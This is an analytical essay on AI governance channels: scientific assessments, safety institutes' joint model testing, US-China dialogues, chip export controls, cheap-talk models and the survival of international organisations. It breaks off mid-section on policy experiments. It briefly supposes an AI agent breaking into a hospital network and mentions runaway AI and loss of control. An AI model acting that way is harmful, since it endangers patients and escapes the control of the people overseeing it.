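# International scientific assessments and unofficial dialogues as lasting channels for AI governance

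## The channels, and what it would mean for them to last

Since 2023, governments and scientists have set up bodies and recurring meetings to exchange knowledge about the risks of advanced AI. "Channel" here means any such body or meeting that brings together experts or officials from several countries. Some channels produce reports, some test models, and some bring Chinese and American experts together for a couple of days. None can order a government or a company to do anything, and critics think they produce little more than talk. Supporters value them mainly for the future, hoping that relationships and shared understanding formed now will still be useful when the few states and firms leading the field can no longer set terms for everyone else.

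### Three families of channel

A scientific assessment is a report in which a selected group of experts reviews the state of knowledge for governments, usually without recommending policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change produces well-known examples. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar commission to establish a scientific position on AI's opportunities and risks. They expected difficulties because there was little research on advanced AI to assess and governments might politicize the work. Two such efforts now exist for AI. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors, chairs it. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August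 2025.

The second family consists of national AI institutes, government bodies that test AI models and study their safety. Several of them formed an international network in November 2024, and China was not among the founders. Their characteristic work is joint testing, in which several institutes evaluate the same models with agreed methods. In a small example from July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI shortly before its planned release for anyone to download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks.

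Another channel is dialogue between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI governance, even though they have little trust in each other. Some of these dialogues are official, others are private meetings of scientists, scholars and retired officials, and a few fall in between.

### Track one, track two and track 1.5

Diplomats classify such talks by who attends and in what capacity, and official talks between governments are called track one. The first track one talks on AI between the US and China took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), American envoys complained of China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side protested against American restrictions.

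Track two dialogues are talks between experts and former officials who do not represent their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019.

In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials take part in a private capacity alongside outside experts. American and Chinese specialists met this way about twice a year from 2004 to 2019 to discuss nuclear weapons. Santoro and Gromoll, who took part in many of the rounds, reviewed the series in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020). They concede that people often disagree about where the lines between the tracks fall. The talks were also unofficial only to a degree, since the two Chinese partner organisations were think tanks with ties to the army and the foreign ministry. Those ties may be an advantage, because a dialogue among people whom no government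 listens to has little chance of achieving transfer, the passage of an idea or relationship from an unofficial dialogue into official decisions.

### Leverage, and how quickly it may fade

Leverage is the ability a few states and firms now have to set terms for others because they control advanced chips and lead in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Most of this leverage is American.

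The United States restricts the sale of the best chips to China, but for years the restrictions had a large loophole. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were among the top ten importers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule meant to close the loophole. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if their use changes. Washington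 can therefore regain some of the leverage it loses when companies find ways around its chip restrictions.

The number of developers also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier firms in the United States and dozens of strong contenders in China. Three firms under one government can reach an understanding informally, but that probably isn't possible for dozens of firms under a rival government.

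Several groups measure the lead in months, by how long after a leading model appears a follower matches it. The followers they track are Chinese models and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The two categories overlap a good deal, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. CAISI (2026) and AISI run their own tests, and Ahmed (2026), a journalist, gives an estimate in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives the dates of several of the figures below.

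| Date | Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind the best models | about 3 months |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| May 1, 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, behind the frontier | about 8 months |
| May 29, 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind the best closed models | 4 months on average |
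| Mid-2026 | AISI | Open-weight models, hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| October 16, 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, hacking tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
| November 27, 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models behind their competitors | may reach 9 months |

Others find almost no gap between the same models. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the difference between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3% of benchmark score, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

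These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can correspond to a long difference in time. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI's implied eight. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and its figure is close to Epoch's average. The estimates in months look like the better guide.

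How a lag of some months affects a government's leverage depends on what it wants to influence. If it wants a say over what the newest models can do, it keeps that for as long as its own firms lead, and by Epoch AI's measure every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. If it wants to keep a particular capability out of general circulation, it has only until open-weight models catch up, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Access also widens for reasons unrelated to China. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, and they expect governance to become much harder once many actors can afford dangerous systems.

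So the premise that leverage will fade is plausible for any given capability but much less certain for the frontier as a whole. The people who have leverage may also never feel they have enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could safely slow down. None had a clear answer, and she concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

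### The hope and the doubt

The argument for building channels early begins with how slowly trust develops. Santoro and Gromoll report that participants in the nuclear talks needed three to five years to become confident enough to speak frankly, and four or five years to overcome a lack of common terms. Chinese participants understood "deterrence" as something close to blackmail, and they looked alarmed when an American said that the United States wanted to strengthen deterrence.

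Those years are long compared with the months in the table. If a capability spreads from a few firms to the general public in half a year, work on a shared vocabulary has to start before it spreads. That vocabulary will be needed most when no state or firm can impose its own. For example, a Chinese or American AI agent might break into a hospital network in the other country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. An official who already knows their counterpart, and means the same thing by "loss of control", has a better chance of being believed. Meetings take little effort compared with the harm a misunderstanding could do, so on this view it doesn't matter much if most of them lead nowhere.

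The doubters also start from how easy it is to talk. A government that intends to race can join in as readily as one that doesn't, so its presence doesn't reveal its intentions to the other side. Talk also binds no one. At the Geneva meeting, for example, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security advisor at the time, thinks Beijing naturally views American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

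A stronger objection is that if leverage really is fading, the time to get binding commitments is now, while there is still something to trade. Frequent dialogues could make everyone feel they are dealing with the problem while they miss that chance. The personal ties formed there will not restrain a government whose interests have turned against cooperation.

Both sides can accept that meetings cost little and that trust builds slowly. They disagree about whether the understanding people gain changes what governments do under pressure. That is a question of fact, but the evidence organisers most often offer doesn't settle it.

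### Four tests

Organisers can readily show who came and what they published, but neither is enough to show that a dialogue worked. People attend for many reasons, including to gather information or deliver a complaint. Santoro and Gromoll reason that both sides must have found the nuclear talks useful, since many of the same people kept coming for about a decade. That seems fair, but participants can find a dialogue useful for fifteen years without it achieving what its sponsors wanted. One of the essential goals of the nuclear series was to prepare the ground for official talks, and China never agreed to them.

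Publications have a similar weakness. A government may cite a report to support a decision it had already made, or do what the report suggests for some other reason. In the spring of 2026, Washington and Beijing began to explore an emergency channel for AI, an idea that experts had discussed for years. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic with unusual hacking abilities, had prompted the move. Earlier dialogue may have helped the two governments act on that alarm, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

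Harder questions are needed, and four of them apply to every channel, old or new:

1. Does it survive a change of government or funder?
2. Do rivals keep attending?
3. Do governments or firms use its output in decisions that one can identify?
4. Does it work in a crisis?

A channel lasts only if more than the idea behind it survives. When the Trump administration took office in 2025, it showed little interest in the AI talks it inherited, then returned to the subject a year later. A channel that stops and restarts with new people may have lost the relationships and habits that were the reason for having it. Funding also affects whether a channel lasts. A single US defence agency paid for almost all of the nuclear series, and the talks stopped in 2019 when the American side chose to suspend them.

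Attendance by rivals matters most, because allies have plenty of other ways to talk. It is useful for British and American testers to work together on a Chinese model, but that is little evidence of whether Chinese and American testers could do the same. The seniority of the delegates also matters. In the last rounds of the nuclear talks, the Chinese delegations became markedly less senior, which a simple count of meetings would not show.

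The third test requires a specific decision, such as a clause in an agreement or a change in how a firm tests its models, and a chain of evidence linking that decision to the channel. Historians and political scientists call this method process tracing. They follow documents and testimony step by step to test whether a supposed cause produced an outcome. The method works best when they also check whether the decision would have been made anyway. This demanding standard will miss some real influence, since an official who changes her mind during a conversation at a conference may leave no record of it.

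Supporters care most about the last test, which will also have the thinnest record. At their summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report such incidents. He said the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Outsiders can check those preparations in advance, but until an incident occurs they can't check whether either government will answer a warning or believe it, so a channel that has never faced a crisis remains untested.

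## What theory says about talk between rivals and the survival of institutions

No crisis has yet tested the AI channels, but theory offers some guidance on how talk could change what a government does and whether the bodies that host the talk tend to outlast the power that set them up. Political scientists and economists have debated both questions for decades, mostly in relation to trade, pollution and weapons.

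### How experts come to matter

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a special journal issue, gives the best-known account of how experts change governments' minds. Haas called these experts an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems they work on, and standards for what counts as good evidence. They also share a policy project, presumably because they think it will make people better off.

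Interest groups and professions lack some of these features. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. Members of a profession may agree about causes without sharing a political aim. Economists as a whole are a profession, but followers of one school of development economics may form an epistemic community.

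Haas's sequence begins when a government facing a new technical problem can't tell which outcome would serve it, because the results of each option are hard to estimate and depend on what other states do. Officials usually follow habit and ask for help only after a crisis, though experts sometimes cause the shock themselves by publishing an alarming finding.

The officials then turn to specialists, who explain causes and effects, show how the problem is connected to other problems, and help the government work out its interests, sometimes changing its view of them. They can also narrow the options by showing that some won't work. Some specialists take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their views become part of the routine. If their colleagues abroad do the same, the policies of several states may converge. The other essays in the issue look for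 this sequence in cases including whaling, the ozone layer and nuclear arms control.

Haas writes that once experts have helped to build institutions, cooperation may continue even when no state is powerful enough to compel it. Of his claims, this one matters most to supporters of the AI channels.

Haas also limits the claim, since how far states follow experts' preferences still depends heavily on who holds power. John Ikenberry's contribution, on the economic settlement that Britain and the United States designed after the Second World War, indicated that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. Officials may also want experts to justify a policy they have already chosen or to share the blame. Haas thinks experts invited for these reasons can still steer policy in directions the officials hadn't planned.

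Scholars who studied informal cooperation between ministries of different countries found that the working links faded as an issue became more prominent, because it turned into high politics. AI is now a subject for presidential summits, so specialists who built working relations when few leaders were interested may be pushed aside. Haas, however, cites Diana Crane's research on international scientific associations, which found that shared beliefs about causes explained outcomes better than the channels through which the scientists worked. If that holds for AI, a dialogue could have effects even after its sponsors drop it, provided its participants come to see the problem in the same way. Without that agreement, it may have no effect, however long it runs.

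American and Chinese AI experts probably do not yet form a single epistemic community. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry, which suggests that the two sides did not share a view of what causes the danger. Haas notes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. Agreement among experts would not guarantee cooperation. Haas gives the example of international commodity agreements, where the attempt at coordination collapsed after a consensus emerged that cooperation would bring no joint gains.

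It is also hard to say how often the whole sequence occurs. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research was limited to groups of scientists and to single cases. Researchers are likely to choose cases in which experts seem to have mattered, so these studies can show that the sequence is possible but not how often it occurs. Haas had asked for more demanding research that compared countries with and without an active community, and the periods before, during and after its activity.

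### What a rival can believe

The experts Haas describes supply knowledge about how the world works, such as what a chemical does to the ozone layer. He explicitly excludes guesses about other governments' intentions. Yet much of what American and Chinese officials want to learn from each other is either about intentions or about facts that only one side has, such as how capable an unreleased model is or how close a company came to losing control of one. The person who knows the answer often has a reason to distort it.

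Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of talk between parties whose interests partly differ. A speaker who knows some fact sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. They want somewhat different actions, and both know it. Economists call this cheap talk because messages are free to send and the listener can't check them. The model shows how much information still gets through.

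Suppose that a scientist in one country has found a new risk in AI models, and that an official in a rival country must decide how strongly to respond. The severity of the risk, *m*, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the scientist knows it. The official picks a response, *y*, on the same scale. The official would like the response to match the severity exactly, while the scientist would like it to be higher by a fixed amount, *b*. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they wanted:

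- official's loss = (*y* − *m*)²
- scientist's loss = (*y* − *m* − *b*)²

Complete honesty can't last here. Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the true severity is 0.40. If the official believed every number, the scientist would report 0.45 and get the response she wanted. The official can work this out and would adjust her numbers downward, which would give her reason to raise them further.

A coarser kind of honesty can last. The scientist says only which of a few bands the severity falls into, and the official responds with the middle of that band. She doesn't exaggerate by a whole band because that would push the response too far even for her. For this to work, a scientist who finds the severity exactly on the border between two bands must be indifferent between the two messages. That condition makes each band wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* bands, the extra widths add up to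 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and since the whole scale has length 1, the bands fit only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

At *b* = 0.05, the extra widths take up 0.6 of the scale with three bands and would take up 1.2 with four, so at most three distinguishable messages are possible. Splitting the remaining 0.4 equally and adding the extra widths makes the bands about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 wide, from lowest to highest, with cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. The official responds with about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. At the upper cut-off the scientist wants a response of 0.52, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73, so she gains nothing by switching messages.

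The next table repeats the calculation for other values of *b*. The last column shows how much talk reduces the official's expected loss, as a share of the loss from hearing nothing and always responding with 0.5.

| Gap *b* | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
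| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Once the scientist and the official differ by a quarter of the scale, which is well short of total opposition, the scientist sends the same message whatever she has found, and the official learns nothing. But a gap of a twentieth of the scale still leaves most of the benefit of talking, so the doubters' claim that talk between rivals is empty is too strong as a general rule.

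The messages are also least exact in the direction the speaker wants to exaggerate. An alarmed scientist can convey quite precisely that a risk is small, but her word "severe" covers everything above 0.47. If the speaker wants a weaker response, as a company protecting its product might, the bands reverse, with cut-offs at 0.53 and 0.87. The speaker's most exact message is then that the risk lies above 0.87, because nobody trying to play down a risk would falsely say it was that high. A company's warning about its own model therefore deserves more belief than the same warning from a competitor.

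Distrust also hurts the speaker. At *b* = 0.05, the scientist's expected loss is about 0.018. If she could commit to telling the exact truth, her expected loss would fall to 0.0025, even though she would never get the slightly stronger response she wanted. Both sides would gain from a way to make her word reliable.

Talk can fail even when interests closely match. Every cheap-talk game also has an outcome in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker, knowing that, says nothing meaningful. Three messages are possible at *b* = 0.05 only if both people understand them to mean the same three bands. Long acquaintance could help people reach that understanding even if it didn't change their interests. Participants in the US–China nuclear talks seem to have been building this kind of understanding in the years they spent finding common terms.

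The model also suggests that whoever chooses the delegates has to trade credibility abroad against influence at home. Scientists from two countries may differ less than their governments do, so they can tell each other more. Someone with close ties to an army or a ministry is well placed to carry an idea into official decisions, but probably shares much of that institution's outlook, so listeners on the other side will discount what that person says.

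Good intelligence about the other side may not solve the problem. Moreno de Barreda (2010) found in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* that a speaker's messages can become less informative when the listener has some imperfect information of her own. This is plausibly because such a listener reacts less to each message, which tempts the speaker to overstate. Governments that spy on each other's AI companies may be in this position.

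### Claims that someone can check

The results are very different when speakers can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of research to Grossman and Milgrom, who in 1981 each studied speakers who can withhold information but can't lie. In this setting, even speakers with bad news find it hard to stay silent.

Suppose that several companies have each tested a model for a dangerous capability, that the results are spread evenly from 0 (harmless) to 1, and that every company wants to look harmless. Outsiders would not believe a company's unsupported word, but they do believe published results. If outsiders assume that a silent company has an average result of 0.5, every company with a result below 0.5 gains by publishing. The remaining results lie between 0.5 and 1, so outsiders now assume 0.75 for a silent company, and every company below 0.75 publishes.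 The same reasoning applies at 0.875 and so on, until outsiders assume that a silent company has the worst possible result, and all the results are revealed.

Joint tests are meant to put some claims about AI in this better situation. The reasoning depends on conditions that AI companies and governments often don't meet. Outsiders have to know that a result exists, but a company can plausibly say it never ran the test. The test has to cover the model that matters, but a developer could submit one model and keep back a stronger one. Publishing the result also has to be harmless in itself, which isn't true of a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks.

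Rivals can check some things without cooperating, because anyone in any country can test an open-weight model once it is released. Conversation adds most on closed models, internal accidents and plans, because outsiders have no access to them. Plans are the hardest to check, because a government cannot learn from testing a model whether another government will keep a promise next year.

The paper's title refers to a case between lying without penalty and full proof, in which people can lie but face a penalty for it. Scientists talking to other scientists are often in that position. Their standing depends on claims that colleagues may later examine, and a researcher caught misstating a result can lose the respect of the whole field. Haas's account and the economists' models support each other here, because people who agree on what counts as good evidence can more easily notice when one of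 them is distorting it.

### Cheaper to keep than to build

Even a channel that carries useful information may depend on a powerful founder to keep it going. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane asked whether international rules and institutions could continue after the decline of a hegemon, a state strong enough to set the terms for others, as the United States was after 1945.

His answer is that an institution gives its members information about one another and makes agreements easier to reach. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) sets out the argument that founding an institution requires long and difficult negotiation, so states that have done it once are reluctant to do it again. They will keep even a mediocre institution as long as the information it provides is worth more than the cost of running it.

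Suppose a body brings its members benefits worth 10 a year and costs 6 a year to run. A better-designed replacement would bring benefits worth 12 a year for the same running cost, but negotiating it would cost 30. At an extra 2 a year, the members would need fifteen years to recover that cost, so they will probably keep the existing body. The founder's strength matters to this choice only if the founder was covering the costs, or if the benefits depended on its power to make others comply.

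Eilstrup-Sangiovanni lists further reasons Keohane and like-minded scholars have given for why institutions survive. Members learn to use an institution well and adapt their own laws and practices to it. It also becomes more valuable to each member as more states follow its rules. Adding a new problem to an existing body's agenda is easier than founding another body. Keohane concluded that institutions tend to evolve rather than disappear.

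John Mearsheimer replied in 1994 for the realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power and interests of states. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes the realist view, strong states create and maintain institutions for their own purposes, so the institutions should change when power shifts or those states' interests change. Some scholars allow for a delay, since governments don't constantly reconsider their interests and changing course is difficult.

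Both positions allow an institution to survive its founders' decline for a while, but they differ over how long it survives and whether it still constrains anyone. The commissions that governed shipping on the Danube and the Rhine give some support to each. Keohane's followers can point out that both commissions survived the First World War, in which their members fought each other. They probably survived in part because their expertise and authority would have been hard to replace. Mearsheimer's followers can point to the change in who ran them. The victors expelled Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from the Danube commission, and the Rhine commission's headquarters moved from Mannheim in Germany to Strasbourg in France.

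Keohane's argument gives little reason to expect informal channels to last. A dialogue is easy to set up, so a government that drops one can expect to start another when it wants to. Trust is harder to build, and it belongs to individuals who retire or change jobs. Apart from realism, the main theories that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reviews all imply that formal organisations should last longer than informal ones. Formal bodies have more sunk costs, more rules that members have written into domestic law, and permanent staff who look for new tasks when the old ones run out.

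A channel could gain some of this protection without becoming a treaty organisation if its participants changed their own rules or procedures to support it. For example, two governments might require their companies to report serious AI incidents so that they had information to share over an emergency line, or several institutes might rewrite their procedures around common tests. Leaving would then mean undoing that work, a reason to stay that governments lack when a meeting changes nothing at home.

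### How many organisations die

For a long time most scholars took the survival of international organisations for granted. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tested this assumption by recording what had happened by 2015 to 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. She included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted an organisation as dead if its members had dissolved it, its treaty had expired, another organisation had replaced or absorbed it, or it had shown no activity for more than ten years.

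By this definition, 218 of the 561 organisations (39%) had died. Their average age at death was 23, and about half had lasted less than two decades. Deaths rose in times of upheaval. In the 1940s, 29% of the organisations then in existence died. The share was 5% in the 1980s, then rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which extends the period to 2016, also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

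Successors took over from 61 of the organisations that ended, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with other bodies or were absorbed. Excluding these, about a fifth of all the organisations ended with no other body formally taking over. The lower figure is better for judging whether cooperation on a subject stopped. For AI channels, the question is whether particular relationships and habits continue. The higher figure, which includes organisations that were replaced, merged or absorbed, is closer to that question because a successor often has different members and a different mandate.

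An institution's formal survival can also be misleading. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) measured how active international economic organisations had been since 1950. About 52% were functioning, about 10% were essentially dead, and the other 38% or so were what she calls zombies, which persist in name but do very little. Classifying organisations only as alive or dead would count many of these zombies as alive.

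Dormant bodies sometimes recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, an organisation of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and resumed in 2012 after the Arab Spring. In an August 2026 policy brief for the UN University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record before declaring it obsolete. The same could be done for a dialogue if its organisers published when it met and who came.

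Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of an organisation raises or lowers its risk of ceasing to exist at any given time. Her coefficients imply that each additional member state goes with a risk about 3% lower, though she acknowledges that this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. Technical and scientific organisations had a risk about 40% below that of economic ones. Security organisations did worst. Their risk was nearly 80% above that of economic organisations if those that merged or had successors are counted as survivors. Young organisations were the most vulnerable, and those that survived their first thirty years or so tended to last.

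Organisations with worldwide membership died less often than regional ones, 28% against 41%. The statistical model gives a much larger difference, with European bodies seven times as likely to die as global ones, but that figure is hard to interpret. The same model links restricted membership to a lower risk of death, which contradicts the accompanying text. Because geographic scope and restrictions on membership overlap so heavily, the simple percentages are probably the safer guide.

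In a small sample from the period around the First World War, technical organisations survived more often than economic or security ones. Of 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 had ended by 1929, including 2 of the 19 technical ones, 6 of the 10 economic ones and both security ones. The telegraph and postal unions of the nineteenth century still exist.

One of the survivors, an international conference on railways, shows the risk of treating AI as a matter of technical cooperation. The conference had the technical task of making rolling stock interchangeable across Europe, but armies moved by rail, so France and Germany fought for control of it. It was practically deadlocked after 1914 and dissolved in 1938. AI safety testing also has both technical and military importance, since a method for measuring how well a model breaks into networks interests both engineers and armed forces.

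Research on what happens when members leave is the most relevant to channels that depend heavily on American power. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers exits from 1815 to 2014, finds that one member's departure may not affect an organisation's lifespan, while several departures raise the risk that it will die. When a region's dominant power leaves, the remaining members may reform the organisation and make it stronger. This fits Keohane's view better than Mearsheimer's, although a state that leaves while still powerful differs somewhat from one whose power has faded.

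Size offers some protection too. *The Death of Major International Organizations* reports that major bodies are dissolved much less often than minor ones, but it still counts 21 that have died since 1815. In Gray's data, the organisations that stayed active tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and make policy on their own. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that organisations are less durable than most theories had led scholars to expect, but more durable than many realists assume. That seems fair, and it is a reason to expect less from Keohane's mechanism, though not to reject it.

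### What the counts leave out

Hardly any of the AI channels would qualify for Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset. She excludes bodies with only two member states, bodies whose main members aren't states, and ad hoc conferences, which rules out both the official and unofficial talks between Washington and Beijing. She also excludes organisations created by other organisations, which would rule out the UN's scientific panel on AI. An earlier study, covering 1981 to 1992, included such offshoots and found that they died at a significantly higher rate than organisations founded directly by states.

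The predictors of survival for organisations don't carry over easily to informal dialogues either. An organisation with a hundred members can lose one and continue, but a dialogue between two countries ends when either of them leaves. Its small size, narrow membership and limited staff also count against it, as does any connection with security. But it needs almost no money and no legislature has to approve it, so it can stop and restart in a way a treaty organisation can't. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences on survival, because informal dialogues often leave neither a founding treaty nor a date of closure. People tend to remember the ones that lasted, and without a list of those that didn't, nobody can calculate how often they fail.

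An unofficial dialogue might also end because officials have started meeting directly. Its founders would regard that as success, although a count of surviving dialogues would exclude it. The relationships between participants, which supporters of dialogue value most, can outlast the meetings or end before them. Two scientists may still answer each other's calls ten years after the final session, or a series may continue after both have retired and the relationship has lapsed.

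## What experiments show about expert consensus, briefings and contact

Researchers can test whether meetings and information change people, though usually with subjects who are easier to recruit than diplomats. They have measured what happens when members of the public learn that scientists agree, when politicians hear a summary of research, and when people from hostile groups spend time together. International AI assessments and unofficial dialogues depend on all three having some effect.

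### Telling people that scientists agree

The widest test of a consensus message, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), recruited 10,527 people online in the summer of 2023 and divided them at random into three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read this and also read that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day. Everyone then read a paragraph about a science fiction film, as a distraction, before answering questions about the climate.

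Participants initially underestimated the scientists' agreement by about 12 percentage points on average. The Chinese sample was furthest off, at 21 points. The table shows how much people who read the simple 97% message differed from the control group afterwards, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary).

| What the researchers asked about | Difference from the control group |
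|---|---|
| Share of climate scientists who agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Belief that it is a crisis | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for society doing more about it | 0.02 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 puts the average person who saw the message above about 68% of the control group, where 50% would mean no effect. A difference of 0.02 gives 51%. People learned what scientists think, but their own views barely changed. There was weak evidence that the message had no effect on support for action, as the data were about 1.6 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

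The test may understate the effect somewhat. The participants were younger and better educated than the general public, so many probably believed in climate change already, and the question about action named no policy. But an earlier meta-analysis also found that messages did not raise support for action, although some experiments, mostly American, did find an effect. The survey typically took about six minutes, so it can't show how long even the large effect lasted. Other studies that Većkalov and colleagues cite found that people still understood the consensus better days or weeks later.

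Adding the 88% figure did not further increase belief, worry or support. One explanation the researchers offer is that 88% may be too low to convince people, since other studies have found that even a little visible dissent weakens these messages.

That is a problem for AI, where experts disagree much more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so some researchers must have given figures far above the median. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning to look for the reasons.

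Experts may agree more on broader questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and the panel gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a loss of that size is far less severe than extinction. An assessment that quoted the 10% figure without the definition would mislead its readers.

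Honest reporting of disagreement could also make some readers less concerned. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, researchers told some people that scientific agreement was high (97%) and others that it was low (63%), and beliefs shifted with people's impressions of the consensus. An official who had assumed that most AI experts expected disaster might worry less after learning how much their opinions vary. The official's view of expert opinion would then be more accurate, but this may not be the effect that supporters of AI assessments want.

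A direct warning about AI can raise an audience's estimate of the risk, at least briefly. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that regards advanced AI as an extinction threat, gave a short talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares compared the answers that the same 89 people gave before and after. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

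People who knew little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The study had no control group, the audience chose to attend, and the speaker helped to write up the results, so the overall rise is weak evidence that such events persuade people in general. The difference between novices and experts is more interesting, though ten experts are too few to establish it. Most delegates to AI dialogues have heard the arguments before, so a persuasive speaker may have less effect on them than on the officials they report to.

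### Briefing people who can act

Theories of lobbying and legislative committees assume that information changes what politicians support, but Zelizer (2018) noted in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* that little direct evidence supported this.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the best evidence since then, from two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then give up part of an experimental budget to learn the result of one foreign trial. They were willing to pay about $36 on average, and those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it. Larger studies changed their estimates more, and a study from the United States had about as much effect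 as one from Jamaica or Colombia. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates.

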